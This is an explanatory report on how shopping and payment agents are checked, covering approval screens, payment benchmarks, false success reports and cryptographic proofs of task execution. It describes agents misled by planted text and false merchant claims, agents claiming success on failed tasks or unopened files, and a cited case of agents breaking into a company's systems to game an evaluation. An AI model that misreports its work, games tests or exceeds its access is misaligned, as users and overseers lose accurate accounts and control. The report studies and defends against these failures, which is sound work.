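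A second model can instead review the finished transaction. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 review half of his scenarios, and it stopped 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for his guard. The reviewer detected some risks in advance that a check of simulated effects would miss, such as a large trade with no minimum price. But when Ghosh also gave it the simulated effects, its overall rate stayed the same and it got worse at stopping one attack, in which the owner of an exchange replaced the exchange's program after the simulation. The reviewer approved two of five such transactions without the simulation and all five with it, presumably because the simulated result looked harmless.

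*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a design for shopping agents in which a second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If that model doesn't find enough support for the purchase, the software stops the agent at the confirmation step. This could prevent an agent from buying on a vague preference. In the shoe example, though, the second model would read the same false description as the first, and if it believed the claim, it would find enough support for the purchase. To catch the lie, it would need information from someone other than the merchant, such as the stock list of the shop selling the $95 pair.

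### What a person can see before approving

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL* that human approval protects a payment only if the agent can't supply the approval itself. When a person approves the payment, the protection depends on what they can notice on the screen.

A user can spot a wrong size, an unwanted pair of socks or a higher price than they expected on AP2's confirmation screen. The order doesn't include the cheaper listing the agent rejected or the sentence that led the agent to reject it. AP2 also lets a bank or another party demand an additional identity check, which makes it harder for a thief to approve the order but doesn't tell the user about the cheaper listing.

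When the user plans to be absent, the agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the request so the user can correct a misunderstanding, such as the wrong model of shoe. But the agent does much of its shopping afterwards, when the user is no longer there to see any false claims it reads. A dishonest merchant also has no reason to bring the user back to confirm the order.

#### An experiment with approval screens

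Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval screen leads to better decisions. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests.

In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. The reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step in which the agent copied the invoice rows.

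| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

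Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising that information may also have helped, but with only 20 people per screen, the study was too small to tell. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

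Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Ordinary shoppers might do worse, since half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the volunteers had nothing to do but review them.

The better screens also depended on a restriction the user had stated. In the shoe example, the user never asked for the cheaper pair, so showing the original request beside the order would reveal no conflict. A useful screen would have to show that another seller listed a matching pair for $95 and that the agent rejected it because of an unconfirmed claim. Software could take the other offer from saved listings, as A-VIP's warning does. Showing why the agent rejected it requires a reliable record of the agent's reasons, and the agent's own explanation may repeat the false claim.

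#### Too many requests for approval

Extra approval prompts help only if people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In another category, with 31 reports, the prompts showed commands but not their effects on the user's files.

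A shopper would face far fewer prompts than a programmer, so the fatigue may set in more slowly. But A-VIP's warning appeared whenever an honest request for a more expensive product didn't include a budget. Someone who usually buys the better shoes would get used to dismissing it, and a warning caused by a false claim about what was in stock would look the same.

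## How often do agents pay correctly but fail the task?

The rate varies widely by task. In the most direct test, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave agents running on twelve models small sums to spend on data. In short payment tasks, agents made no payment or budget errors but still failed about 6% of the time. On harder research questions, they failed 65% of the time.

The agent may not tell the user that it failed. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, agents claimed success on nearly half of the tasks they failed. Both the failures and the false claims can happen without an attacker, so the checks that stop a redirected payment don't help.

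### Six questions about one shoe order

A completed payment shows only that money moved. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) lists six questions that an agent's transaction raises and argues that no single signal is enough to answer them all. If a user asks for size 10 shoes and the agent pays $95 for a pair that arrives in size 8, the payment has succeeded but the task has failed.

| Question | Name in *RAILS* | Answer for the shoe order |
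|---|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to act? | Authorisation | Yes, the user approved the purchase |
| What did the agent do? | Execution | It ordered one pair and paid $95 |
| Did that meet the obligation? | Performance | No, the user asked for size 10 |
| Who or what caused the failure? | Attribution | It depends on the size in the signed order |
| What was lost? | Loss | Up to $95, plus time and perhaps return postage |
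| What should follow? | Settlement | An exchange, a refund or compensation from whoever was at fault |

AP2's mandates show whether the user authorised the purchase and record part of how it was carried out. The order file also helps show where a mistake happened. If a user wanted size 10 but received size 8, and the order file lists size 10, the merchant probably packed the wrong box. If the file lists size 8, the merchant sent what the agent ordered, and the mistake happened earlier. The agent may have picked the wrong option on the page or used an old size from the user's profile.

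de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that payment and authorisation systems can't catch a case like the size 8 order, in which the merchant is honest and the agent asked for the wrong thing. Their other examples are an agent that books a flight from the wrong airport and one that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. An airline that flies on the booked date has kept its promise, so the traveller could lose the whole fare although no company broke an agreement.

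Two identical failures can also cause different losses. If the shop offers free returns, the wrong size may only delay the user by a few days. If the user needed the shoes for a race that weekend, a full refund would not make up for not having them in time.

Both authors work at Evolutionairy AI and use the list to argue for their own protocol, so their claim that no existing system answers all six questions needs some caution. The distinctions are useful even if no one adopts the protocol.

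### Why the obligation is partly unstated

Judging whether an agent met its obligation requires knowing what the obligation was, and a request in ordinary language rarely states all of it. The shoe buyer didn't say that they preferred the cheaper pair, or that the shoes should be new and arrive within a week or two. People apply such conditions without listing them when they shop for themselves, but an agent has to guess them or ask.

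*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tests agents in a simulated shop. Each simulated customer wants a fixed set of products, but the agent isn't shown which ones. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 10, a customer at difficulty *d* withholds each hint about size, colour, fit or budget with probability *d*/10. If these choices are independent, a customer at difficulty 5 who has all four hints will give all of them 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the time.

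The researchers can still grade the result because they chose the correct cart in advance. They acknowledge that this leaves out shoppers who change their minds or would accept several different products. Real purchases have no predetermined correct cart, and the user may only realize they had a requirement when the product that arrives doesn't meet it.

Graders can add unstated conditions too. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked an agent to order a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" on the delivery site DoorDash. The agent put a 20-piece box in the cart. The paper lists this as an example of a wrong product variant, because the order used for comparison had two separate ten-piece boxes. The 20-piece box seems to fit the request better.

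Partial delivery raises a similar problem. In a test case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a buyer requests four units at $90 each, but the seller has only three. The agent checks the stock and allows partial fulfilment, so the buyer pays for three units and the fourth goes on backorder. The agent receives full marks. That score is probably fair for an order like four jars of coffee, but it may not be when the buyer needs the complete order by a deadline, as with a set of matching tyres.

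Sometimes a merchant's website lacks the information needed to judge whether the agent did its task. If the user wanted free returns and the shop's page doesn't say who pays for them, nobody can tell from the page whether the agent chose well. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) therefore also tests merchants' websites, by keeping the agent's task fixed and checking whether each site contains enough information to judge the purchase later.

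### Twelve models with real money

Chen and colleagues gave each model 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, for 1,872 graded runs in total. The agents bought data through x402 and paid in USDC on the Solana blockchain, so the payments were real. The sellers in the payment tasks were simulated. Each task came with a budget, and the agent had to choose sellers, decide what to check and file an expense report.

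In one simple task, the agent had to calculate the combined market value of two companies. All twelve models bought the same two share prices and two company filings for $0.030 and passed.

Of the 80 payment tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, 27 tested buying within a budget, and 26 were adversarial tasks with dishonest sellers. Ordinary software graded the tasks by comparing the charges on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the delivered data and the agent's report. The last column of the table shows the estimated waste per $100 spent.

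| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Research questions passed (of 76) | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 43 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 33 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 28 | $33.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 38 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 28 | $26.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 28 | $37.7 |
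| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 20 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 19 | $58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 25 | $58.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 21 | $66.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 22 | $65.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 18 | $70.8 |

Agents failed 175 of the 960 payment runs. In 119 of these, the agent made a payment or budget error. In the other 56, or 5.8% of all payment runs, it made no such error but failed for another reason.

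Chen and colleagues also assigned each failed run one main cause. Paying twice and paying above the listed price each accounted for 55 runs. Another 25 ended in a wrong answer, and 12 involved wrong data, untraceable data or a failed delivery that the agent reported as received. The main cause was an incorrect expense report in 10 runs and an expired quote or an unapproved seller in another 10. The remaining 8 runs were incomplete.

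#### Paying the same seller twice

The most effective trick was asking for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, which agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, agents paid in 60 of 343 encounters. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a dishonest seller succeeded.

These repeat payments pass a nonce check because each has a new approval, so the agent, or software working alongside it, has to compare the request with earlier receipts. Chen and colleagues recommend doing this and comparing every quote with the listed price.

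Models from the same company behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, and its GPT-6 Luna passed two. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again, while Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. Sonnet had passed every budget task, so an agent that stays within its budget may still be easy to cheat.

In one task, the grading rule failed the agent that spent less. Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010. Opus spent $0.022 in total and passed, while Sonnet spent $0.013 and failed. The rule makes sense for a client who wants an agent to refuse dishonest charges, since the next one could be larger, but a client who cared only about the total bill would have preferred Sonnet's choice.

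#### The same purchase, a different result

The research questions show more clearly that a payment record is a poor guide to whether an agent completed the task. Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget errors, but passed only 33, 28 and 43 of the 76 research questions, respectively.

In one question, agents had to find a cryptocurrency investment pool that met two requirements and explain its high yield. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches and spent the full budget of $0.030. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna reported that no pool met both requirements and scored zero. In another question, GLM 5.3 and Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data, but GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero.

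The 65% failure rate mostly reflects the difficulty of the research questions, which were much harder than the payment tasks. It is not a reliable forecast for shopping, where the agent usually needs to match a product to a request and complete a form.

#### How the benchmark measures waste

Chen and colleagues count the full cost of a failed payment task as wasted. For a research answer, they count a share of the cost equal to the share of marks the answer missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. Costs include the data and the charge for running the model.

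They then assume that a client spends half of every $100 on each kind of task. If *r*ₚ is the wasted share of spending on payment tasks and *r*ᵣ the wasted share on research,

waste per $100 = 50 × *r*ₚ + 50 × *r*ᵣ

For Claude Fable 5.2, the wasted shares were 2.7% and 39.2%:

50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 = 1.35 + 19.60 ≈ $21.0

Very little of this money went to sellers. Fable spent an average of $0.0068 per research question on data and $2.20 on running the model. The measure therefore mostly reflects the cost of work that fell short, rather than money lost in bad purchases. In the payment tasks, a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent also makes the whole run count as waste, and Sonnet 5.5's payment runs cost about 44 cents on average.

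Weighting questions by cost also lowers a model's score if it spends the most on the questions it answers badly. Astra missed 31% of the marks when every question counted equally, but 65.5% when Chen and colleagues weighted the questions by cost.

#### How far the results go

Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The 95% interval for a score of 79 out of 80 runs from 93% to 100%, which includes the 78 out of 80 that two other models scored. The waste estimates are even less certain, ranging from $12.5 to $29.4 for Fable 5.2.

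The sums were also tiny, with budgets of 2.4 and 6 cents in the published examples. For a $95 purchase, an agent might check more carefully, or a seller might try harder to cheat the agent. All the simulated sellers shared one wallet, so the benchmark can't test whether agents notice a suspicious payment address, as they might with independent shops.

DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the research answers and was also one of the twelve models tested, although the researchers reviewed every score by hand. All three authors work at BlockRun, which develops the benchmark and runs the gateway they used to access the models, so the company has an interest in the market it is measuring.

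### Three ways to report a success that didn't happen

An agent may tell a user that their shoes are on the way when no order exists. The cause of this error depends on what the agent had seen.

| What happened | In the shoe order | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The shop's page displayed "order placed", but the shop's server never saved the order, and the agent believed the page | The agent's record supports its report, but the shop's database does not |
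| Misreporting | The shop returned an error message, and the agent told the user that the order had gone through | The agent's own record contradicts its report |
| Exploiting the test | The agent's operator counted any successful receipt as a completed task, so the agent bought a cheap item to get one | The measure of success is satisfied, but the user's request is not |

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines misreporting so that no one has to guess the agent's intentions. An agent overclaims if its final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its context contradicts. An agent therefore doesn't overclaim if it fails and admits the failure, or if it repeats a shop's false confirmation.

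Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme case of agents exploiting a test, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The studies below measure errors and misreporting, often without separating the two.

#### Customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated conversations from the public tau2-bench leaderboard. Agents built on eight families of models changed flights, handled returns and fixed phone problems. The benchmark determines the true outcome by comparing the system's final state with the state the task required.

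Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed conversations for phrases in which the agent claimed success, such as saying that a refund had gone through, or admitted failure.

| Type of service | Conversations | Failures | Failures in which the agent claimed success | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
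| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

The share of failed tasks that agents claimed had succeeded ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may be why agents made so few false claims there, but Advani cautions that results from a single kind of service can't establish the cause. Someone who has ordered shoes usually can't check as quickly, because days may pass before they can tell from a missing parcel that the agent's claim was false.

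People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the phrase search covers only the closing message, so it could count an agent that issued a refund for the wrong amount as a false success, even though the agent's statement was partly true. In another 21% of failures, the closing message contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani left these out of the count of false successes.

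Conversely, an agent can leave the database in the correct final state but break a procedure along the way, for example by skipping a required policy check. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the earlier version of this benchmark, in which this happened in 27% to 78% of the recorded successes.

Advani also analysed AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents record "success" or "fail" at the end of a task. Automated tests check the apps' data to determine the real result. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and in 65.2% of those on a simulated Amazon. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The figures exclude two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

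#### Websites that give false confirmations

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle faulty or misleading websites. They hosted seven consumer websites and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once after a change such as a temporary error, a misleading label or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could work around every change. The researchers judged success by the data on the server, regardless of what the page displayed.

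On the altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. A run counted as finished when the agent ended it, whether or not the agent claimed success, so these figures don't measure false statements. They also don't show how often agents fail this way on ordinary websites, because the researchers altered the sites to cause trouble. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 72.1% of tasks on the normal sites and 44.5% on the altered ones.

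In one task, Gemini had to return a product. The site replied that the request had succeeded but changed nothing on the server. Gemini declared the run finished without opening the order to check its status. This was an error rather than misreporting, because the only evidence the agent had seen supported its conclusion. Agents failed 70% of the runs in which a site gave a false confirmation like this.

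Reading the order page again before finishing would have exposed many of these failures. People coped better with the altered sites. Their first-attempt success rate on a sample of 140 tasks fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the average for six agents on the full set fell by 22.9 percentage points.

#### Shopping

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde built a simulated shop with no payment step, in which eight small and medium-sized open-weight models filled the cart exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. The researchers also compared each action that an agent claimed with the log of its tool calls. The share of claims with no matching call ranged from 5.0% to 15.8%. For example, an agent might say it had added an item when it hadn't. These are percentages of individual claims, not of whole purchases.

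In the same study, Qwen3.5-35B most often put everything the customer wanted into the cart, in 66% of trials, but it also added things the customer did not want. With a score based only on the requested items, a cart with the right shoes and three pairs of unwanted socks would pass.

ClawBench is closer to ordinary shopping. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 153 tasks on 144 live websites and blocked the final request so that no order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 62% of the 16 shopping tasks, and another model completed none. To grade each run, a model compared it with a person's attempt at the same task and with the blocked request.

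Zhang and colleagues use the DoorDash order as their example of a false completion. The agent said that both items in the cart were correct and continued to the checkout, but the request it sent lacked the cart's identifier, so DoorDash could not have accepted the order. The agent's statement was about the cart, not the finished order, so it is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of a false report to the user. Zhang and colleagues do not give a rate for such cases.

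#### Agents that contradict their own records

Smyth and colleagues measured misreporting most directly, but they studied document and code review rather than payments. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line from it. Another model then classified the claims in each agent's report.

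Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in about 53% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in about 28%. The tools worked, and the task could be completed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

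Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs, although it was one of the models that Louck and colleagues found hardest to mislead with a merchant's false statement. A model that is hard to mislead can therefore still misreport its own work. A shopping agent could read three offers and tell its user that it had compared them all, which would leave the user no reason to look for the $95 pair.

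#### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often agents falsely report success in paid consumer purchases. The customer-service and web tests use simulated systems, and ClawBench blocks every order before it reaches the shop.

The payment runs by Chen and colleagues come closest to answering this question because they involved real money. At most 22 of the 960 runs had a false report as their main fault. Ten had an incorrect expense report, and the other 12 are in a category that combines failed deliveries reported as received with wrong or untraceable data. Some runs with a different main fault may also have contained a false report. Even a precise count would apply only to data that arrives within seconds and that software can inspect. For physical goods such as shoes, researchers would have to let agents place real orders, then open the parcels themselves and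 compare the contents with what each agent had told its user.

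## What records can show that an agent did the task?

Records can show what an agent sent, what a server replied and which program ran. Showing that the agent did the task also requires comparing the result with what the user wanted. Ordinary software can make that comparison if the request is exact, such as an order for a specific product number and size. For a research report or a holiday booking, a person or another language model usually has to judge the result.

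*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four ways to confirm that an agent has finished a task. The user can inspect the result, pay a trusted third party to audit it, rely on a cryptographic proof, or have several agents vote and reward those that side with the majority. The paper recommends choosing the check before work starts and splitting the task until each part is small enough to check.

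### The evidence for one shoe order

Suppose an agent reports that the right shoes, in size 10, have been delivered to the user. The table lists the evidence for that claim, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who could falsify it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent | What the agent told the user | Whether any of it happened |
| The tool log | Whoever runs the agent's software | Which requests the agent sent and what came back | Whether the replies were true |
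| A merchant's or carrier's receipt | The company that issued it | That the company confirmed an order or a delivery | What is in the box |
| A cryptographic record of a web exchange | The agent's operator and the witness, acting together | That a particular server sent particular data | Whether the data is true |
| An attestation from protected hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection | That a particular program ran unaltered | Whether the program did what the user needed |
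| Inspection of the shoes | The person who inspects them | The model, size and condition | Whether the user asked for something else |

How records rank as evidence depends on the claim. A hardware attestation is better than a delivery receipt for showing that a data service ran a certain program, but it provides no evidence that a parcel arrived.

A tool log is more reliable than the agent's report if ordinary software writes it and the model can't edit it. If an agent claims a call it never made, the call will be missing from the log. Such a log would also have exposed the fake verification results in Uchibeke's payment contest, because it would have shown no call to the verification tool. But an accurate log can still contain a false reply, such as the altered website's confirmation of a product return it hadn't processed.

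The log may also stop where the agent hands part of the work to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agent it delegated to and sign a report on it. The user's agent then relies on the other agents' checks, so a careless intermediary can approve failed work further down the chain.

A receipt from a merchant or carrier comes from outside the agent's system. AP2's Checkout Receipt confirms only that the merchant accepted the approval. A carrier's delivery scan is better evidence that a parcel arrived, but the carrier doesn't open the box, so a merchant can get a genuine scan for an empty one.

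The user can open the box to check that the right shoes arrived, but this may not convince the merchant, who can't tell whether a buyer seeking a refund has swapped them. Inspecting the result also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. An agent could deliver the right shoes after sending the user's address to five other shops. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, was designed to assess each step because checks of the final state ignore how the agent reached it.

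### How TLSNotary confirms what a server sent

An agent normally exchanges data with a shop over TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". They agree on secret keys for the session and use them to protect their messages, so the agent can be sure that a reply came from the shop. It can't prove this to anyone else, because the same keys would let it forge a reply.

TLSNotary solves this by involving a third party, the notary, in the agent's side of the connection:

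1. The agent and the notary each hold a share of the session keys. Neither can produce a valid message alone.
2. They run the connection together, using a cryptographic method that keeps each share secret. The shop sees an ordinary visitor and doesn't have to change its website.
3. The agent commits to the contents of the exchange, which means that it can't alter them later.
4. The notary signs the commitment without reading the contents. The agent can later reveal selected parts, such as the order number, and keep the delivery address private.

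Anyone who trusts the notary can then confirm that the shop's server sent the revealed text. The notary and the agent's operator could collude to invent an exchange. The record also identifies only the website, so a fraudulent shop can produce a genuine record of a false confirmation.

### How TessPay combines the records

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a payment system that releases money only after checking evidence of the work.

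1. The user's agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate, the documents from AP2's first version. TessPay stores them and records their hashes on a blockchain.
2. An authorisation service gives the agent a token that limits what it may do. The token includes a hash of the agent's configuration, such as its standing instructions and tools, so an altered agent no longer matches.
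3. The user's money goes into escrow, and a service agent starts the task.
4. TLSNotary produces records of three exchanges: the handover of the task to the service agent, that agent's call to its language model, and its call to an outside tool, such as a shop's ordering system.
5. A group of validators checks the records and has to agree that they are valid.
6. TessPay combines the records with the token and a hardware attestation in a bundle called a Proof of Task Execution. It computes one hash for the whole bundle and records that hash on the blockchain.
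7. A program on the blockchain checks the hash before it releases the money.

A separate document for each service agent lists the evidence it has to supply. For a shopping agent, this could include an order receipt.

The single hash in step 6 is a Merkle root. TessPay hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. For four records, with H as the hash function and ‖ joining two values end to end,

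root = H( H( H(*r*₁) ‖ H(*r*₂) ) ‖ H( H(*r*₃) ‖ H(*r*₄) ) )

To prove that *r*₁ belongs to the bundle, the agent has to supply only *r*₁, the hash of *r*₂ and the combined hash of the other two records, so it can keep those three records private. The root proves that nobody has changed the bundle since its creation, but not that the statements in it are true.

TessPay requires more evidence for more expensive purchases. Between $10 and $1,000, which includes the $95 shoes, it requires the full bundle. Above $1,000, it also requires several notaries or an additional hardware attestation. Below $10, it may skip TLSNotary and accept a simpler receipt, so the small web requests that x402 mostly handles would have the weakest evidence.

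Goenka and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of its speed, cost or error rate. They assess its security by reasoning through four attacks, such as a fake deposit and an attempt to collect payment without a proof. None of the four involves an agent supplying genuine records of the wrong purchase. All three authors are affiliated with Tesseris, the project behind the system.

The claim that protected hardware defends the agent against injection attacks is also doubtful. The hardware prevents the machine's owner from altering the agent's program. But the agent reads product descriptions as part of its normal work, so a malicious one can mislead it without altering the program. An agent misled by a false stock claim could therefore still supply a valid attestation.

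A follow-up paper, *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), proposes a register that gives agents, tools and services lasting identities and records proof of what they can do. A user could consult it when choosing an agent, but evidence that an agent can buy shoes doesn't show that it bought the right pair this time.

### How A402 ties payment to execution

An x402 seller can do the work without being paid, or take the money and send nothing. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the work, the payment and the delivery either all succeed or all fail.

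A402 depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer where the processor prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing a running program. The processor can also sign a hash of the program, and this signature, called an attestation, lets a customer confirm that the provider is running the agreed code.

1. The customer deposits money in a shared account on a blockchain. A program called the vault, which also runs in protected hardware, acts for the customer.
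2. The vault sends a request to the provider and sets aside the price. If no valid reply arrives in time, the money returns to the customer's available balance.
3. The provider's protected program carries out the request. It picks a random secret number *t*, encrypts the result with it, and creates an incomplete signature that only *t* can complete. It sends the encrypted result and the incomplete signature to the vault.
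4. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment on the condition that the provider reveals *t*.
5. The provider reveals *t*, and the vault decrypts the result and passes it to the customer.

If the vault stops responding, the provider can collect the money by publishing the completed signature on the blockchain. This also reveals the secret. Completing the signature means adding *t* to a number in it, so if *s*′ is the incomplete number and *s* the completed one,

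*s* = *s*′ + *t*, and therefore *t* = *s* − *s*′

The vault already has *s*′ from step 3 and can calculate *t* as soon as *s* appears, so the provider can't take the money and withhold the result.

Li and colleagues built a prototype that handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with an average time of 0.34 to 0.37 seconds per request. They replaced the service with a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, so the test measures the speed of the payment procedure but not any slowdown that protected hardware might cause for a real service.

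The A402 paper also calculates that 100 requests would cost $3.35 in blockchain fees with A402 and about $95 with x402. The x402 figure is a fixed $0.90 plus $0.94 per request, so A402 becomes cheaper from the third request. The comparison uses Ethereum fees. Most x402 transactions are on Base or Solana, where fees are typically far lower, so the actual saving would be much smaller.

A402's guarantee assumes that the hardware works as promised. Li and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone infers protected data from clues such as how long a calculation takes. An attacker who extracted the provider's signing key could claim payment for work that was never done.

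Even with sound hardware, "correctly executed" means only that the approved program ran on the request. That is strong evidence when the task is a calculation. If the program runs a language model, the attestation shows that the model produced the answer, which may still be wrong. If the task is to buy a pair of shoes, the protected program could place the order but couldn't prove that the warehouse shipped them.

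### A genuine booking for the wrong weekend

In an invented example, a user asks an agent on Wednesday 7 October to book two nights at a particular hotel, starting "next Friday". The agent books the stay from 9 October, but the user meant 16 October. The hotel's website returns a genuine confirmation.

If an agent booked a hotel room for the wrong weekend, a TLSNotary record would still prove that the hotel's server sent the confirmation, and a Merkle root would prove that nobody had changed the record. A hardware attestation would prove that the agent's approved software had run unaltered. None of these would show whether the dates matched the user's request.

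Software could catch the mistake if it had the right dates from another source, such as a calendar the user had picked them from. If the agent wrote the dates into the mandate, the confirmation would match the mandate because both would contain the same error. The best chance to catch the error is before the booking, when the agent can ask the user to confirm "Friday 16 October".

Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no proofs can miss partial failures and subtle departures from a request. For future work, they suggest adding models to TessPay to judge whether the result matches the meaning of the request.

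### Model judges on web tasks

A model judge is a language model that reads the record of an agent's work and decides whether the agent succeeded. Researchers usually use model judges for open-ended tasks because nobody can list every acceptable result in advance.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by web agents, some of them on shopping sites. Experts had labelled each run a success or a failure. The paper also tested the fixed rules that the original benchmarks used for grading.

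| Method | Share of approved runs that had succeeded | Share of successful runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o (judge with the most reliable approvals) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (judge that approved the most successes) | 64.3% | 89.8% |

If a payment system had released money whenever the GPT-4o judge approved a run, about 30% of those payments would have been for failed tasks. The fixed rules wrongly approved fewer runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. For example, a rule that expects one particular listing would reject an agent that found another suitable one.

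Judges were much worse at identifying unintended side effects, such as the purchase of products nobody had requested. When GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. These judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

### What kappa measures

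Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two judges each approve almost everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the records. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

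Suppose two judges each approve 80 of 100 orders. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

Some 2026 studies report high agreement between judges and people, as measured by kappa. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones, while *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) tests agents in conversation with a simulated user.

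| Study | What the judge decided | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Whether a run met each criterion on a list | 0.89 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Whether the agent reached the goals in a set of grading notes | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *iOSWorld* | Whether a run succeeded, based on the whole record | At least 0.64 with each of four people |

Detailed criteria probably help, since the judge then has less to interpret. But the tasks and models differed too, and the human checks were limited. In *iPrefBench*, one person labelled each of the 100 runs, so the study can't show how often people would disagree with each other. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises kappa.

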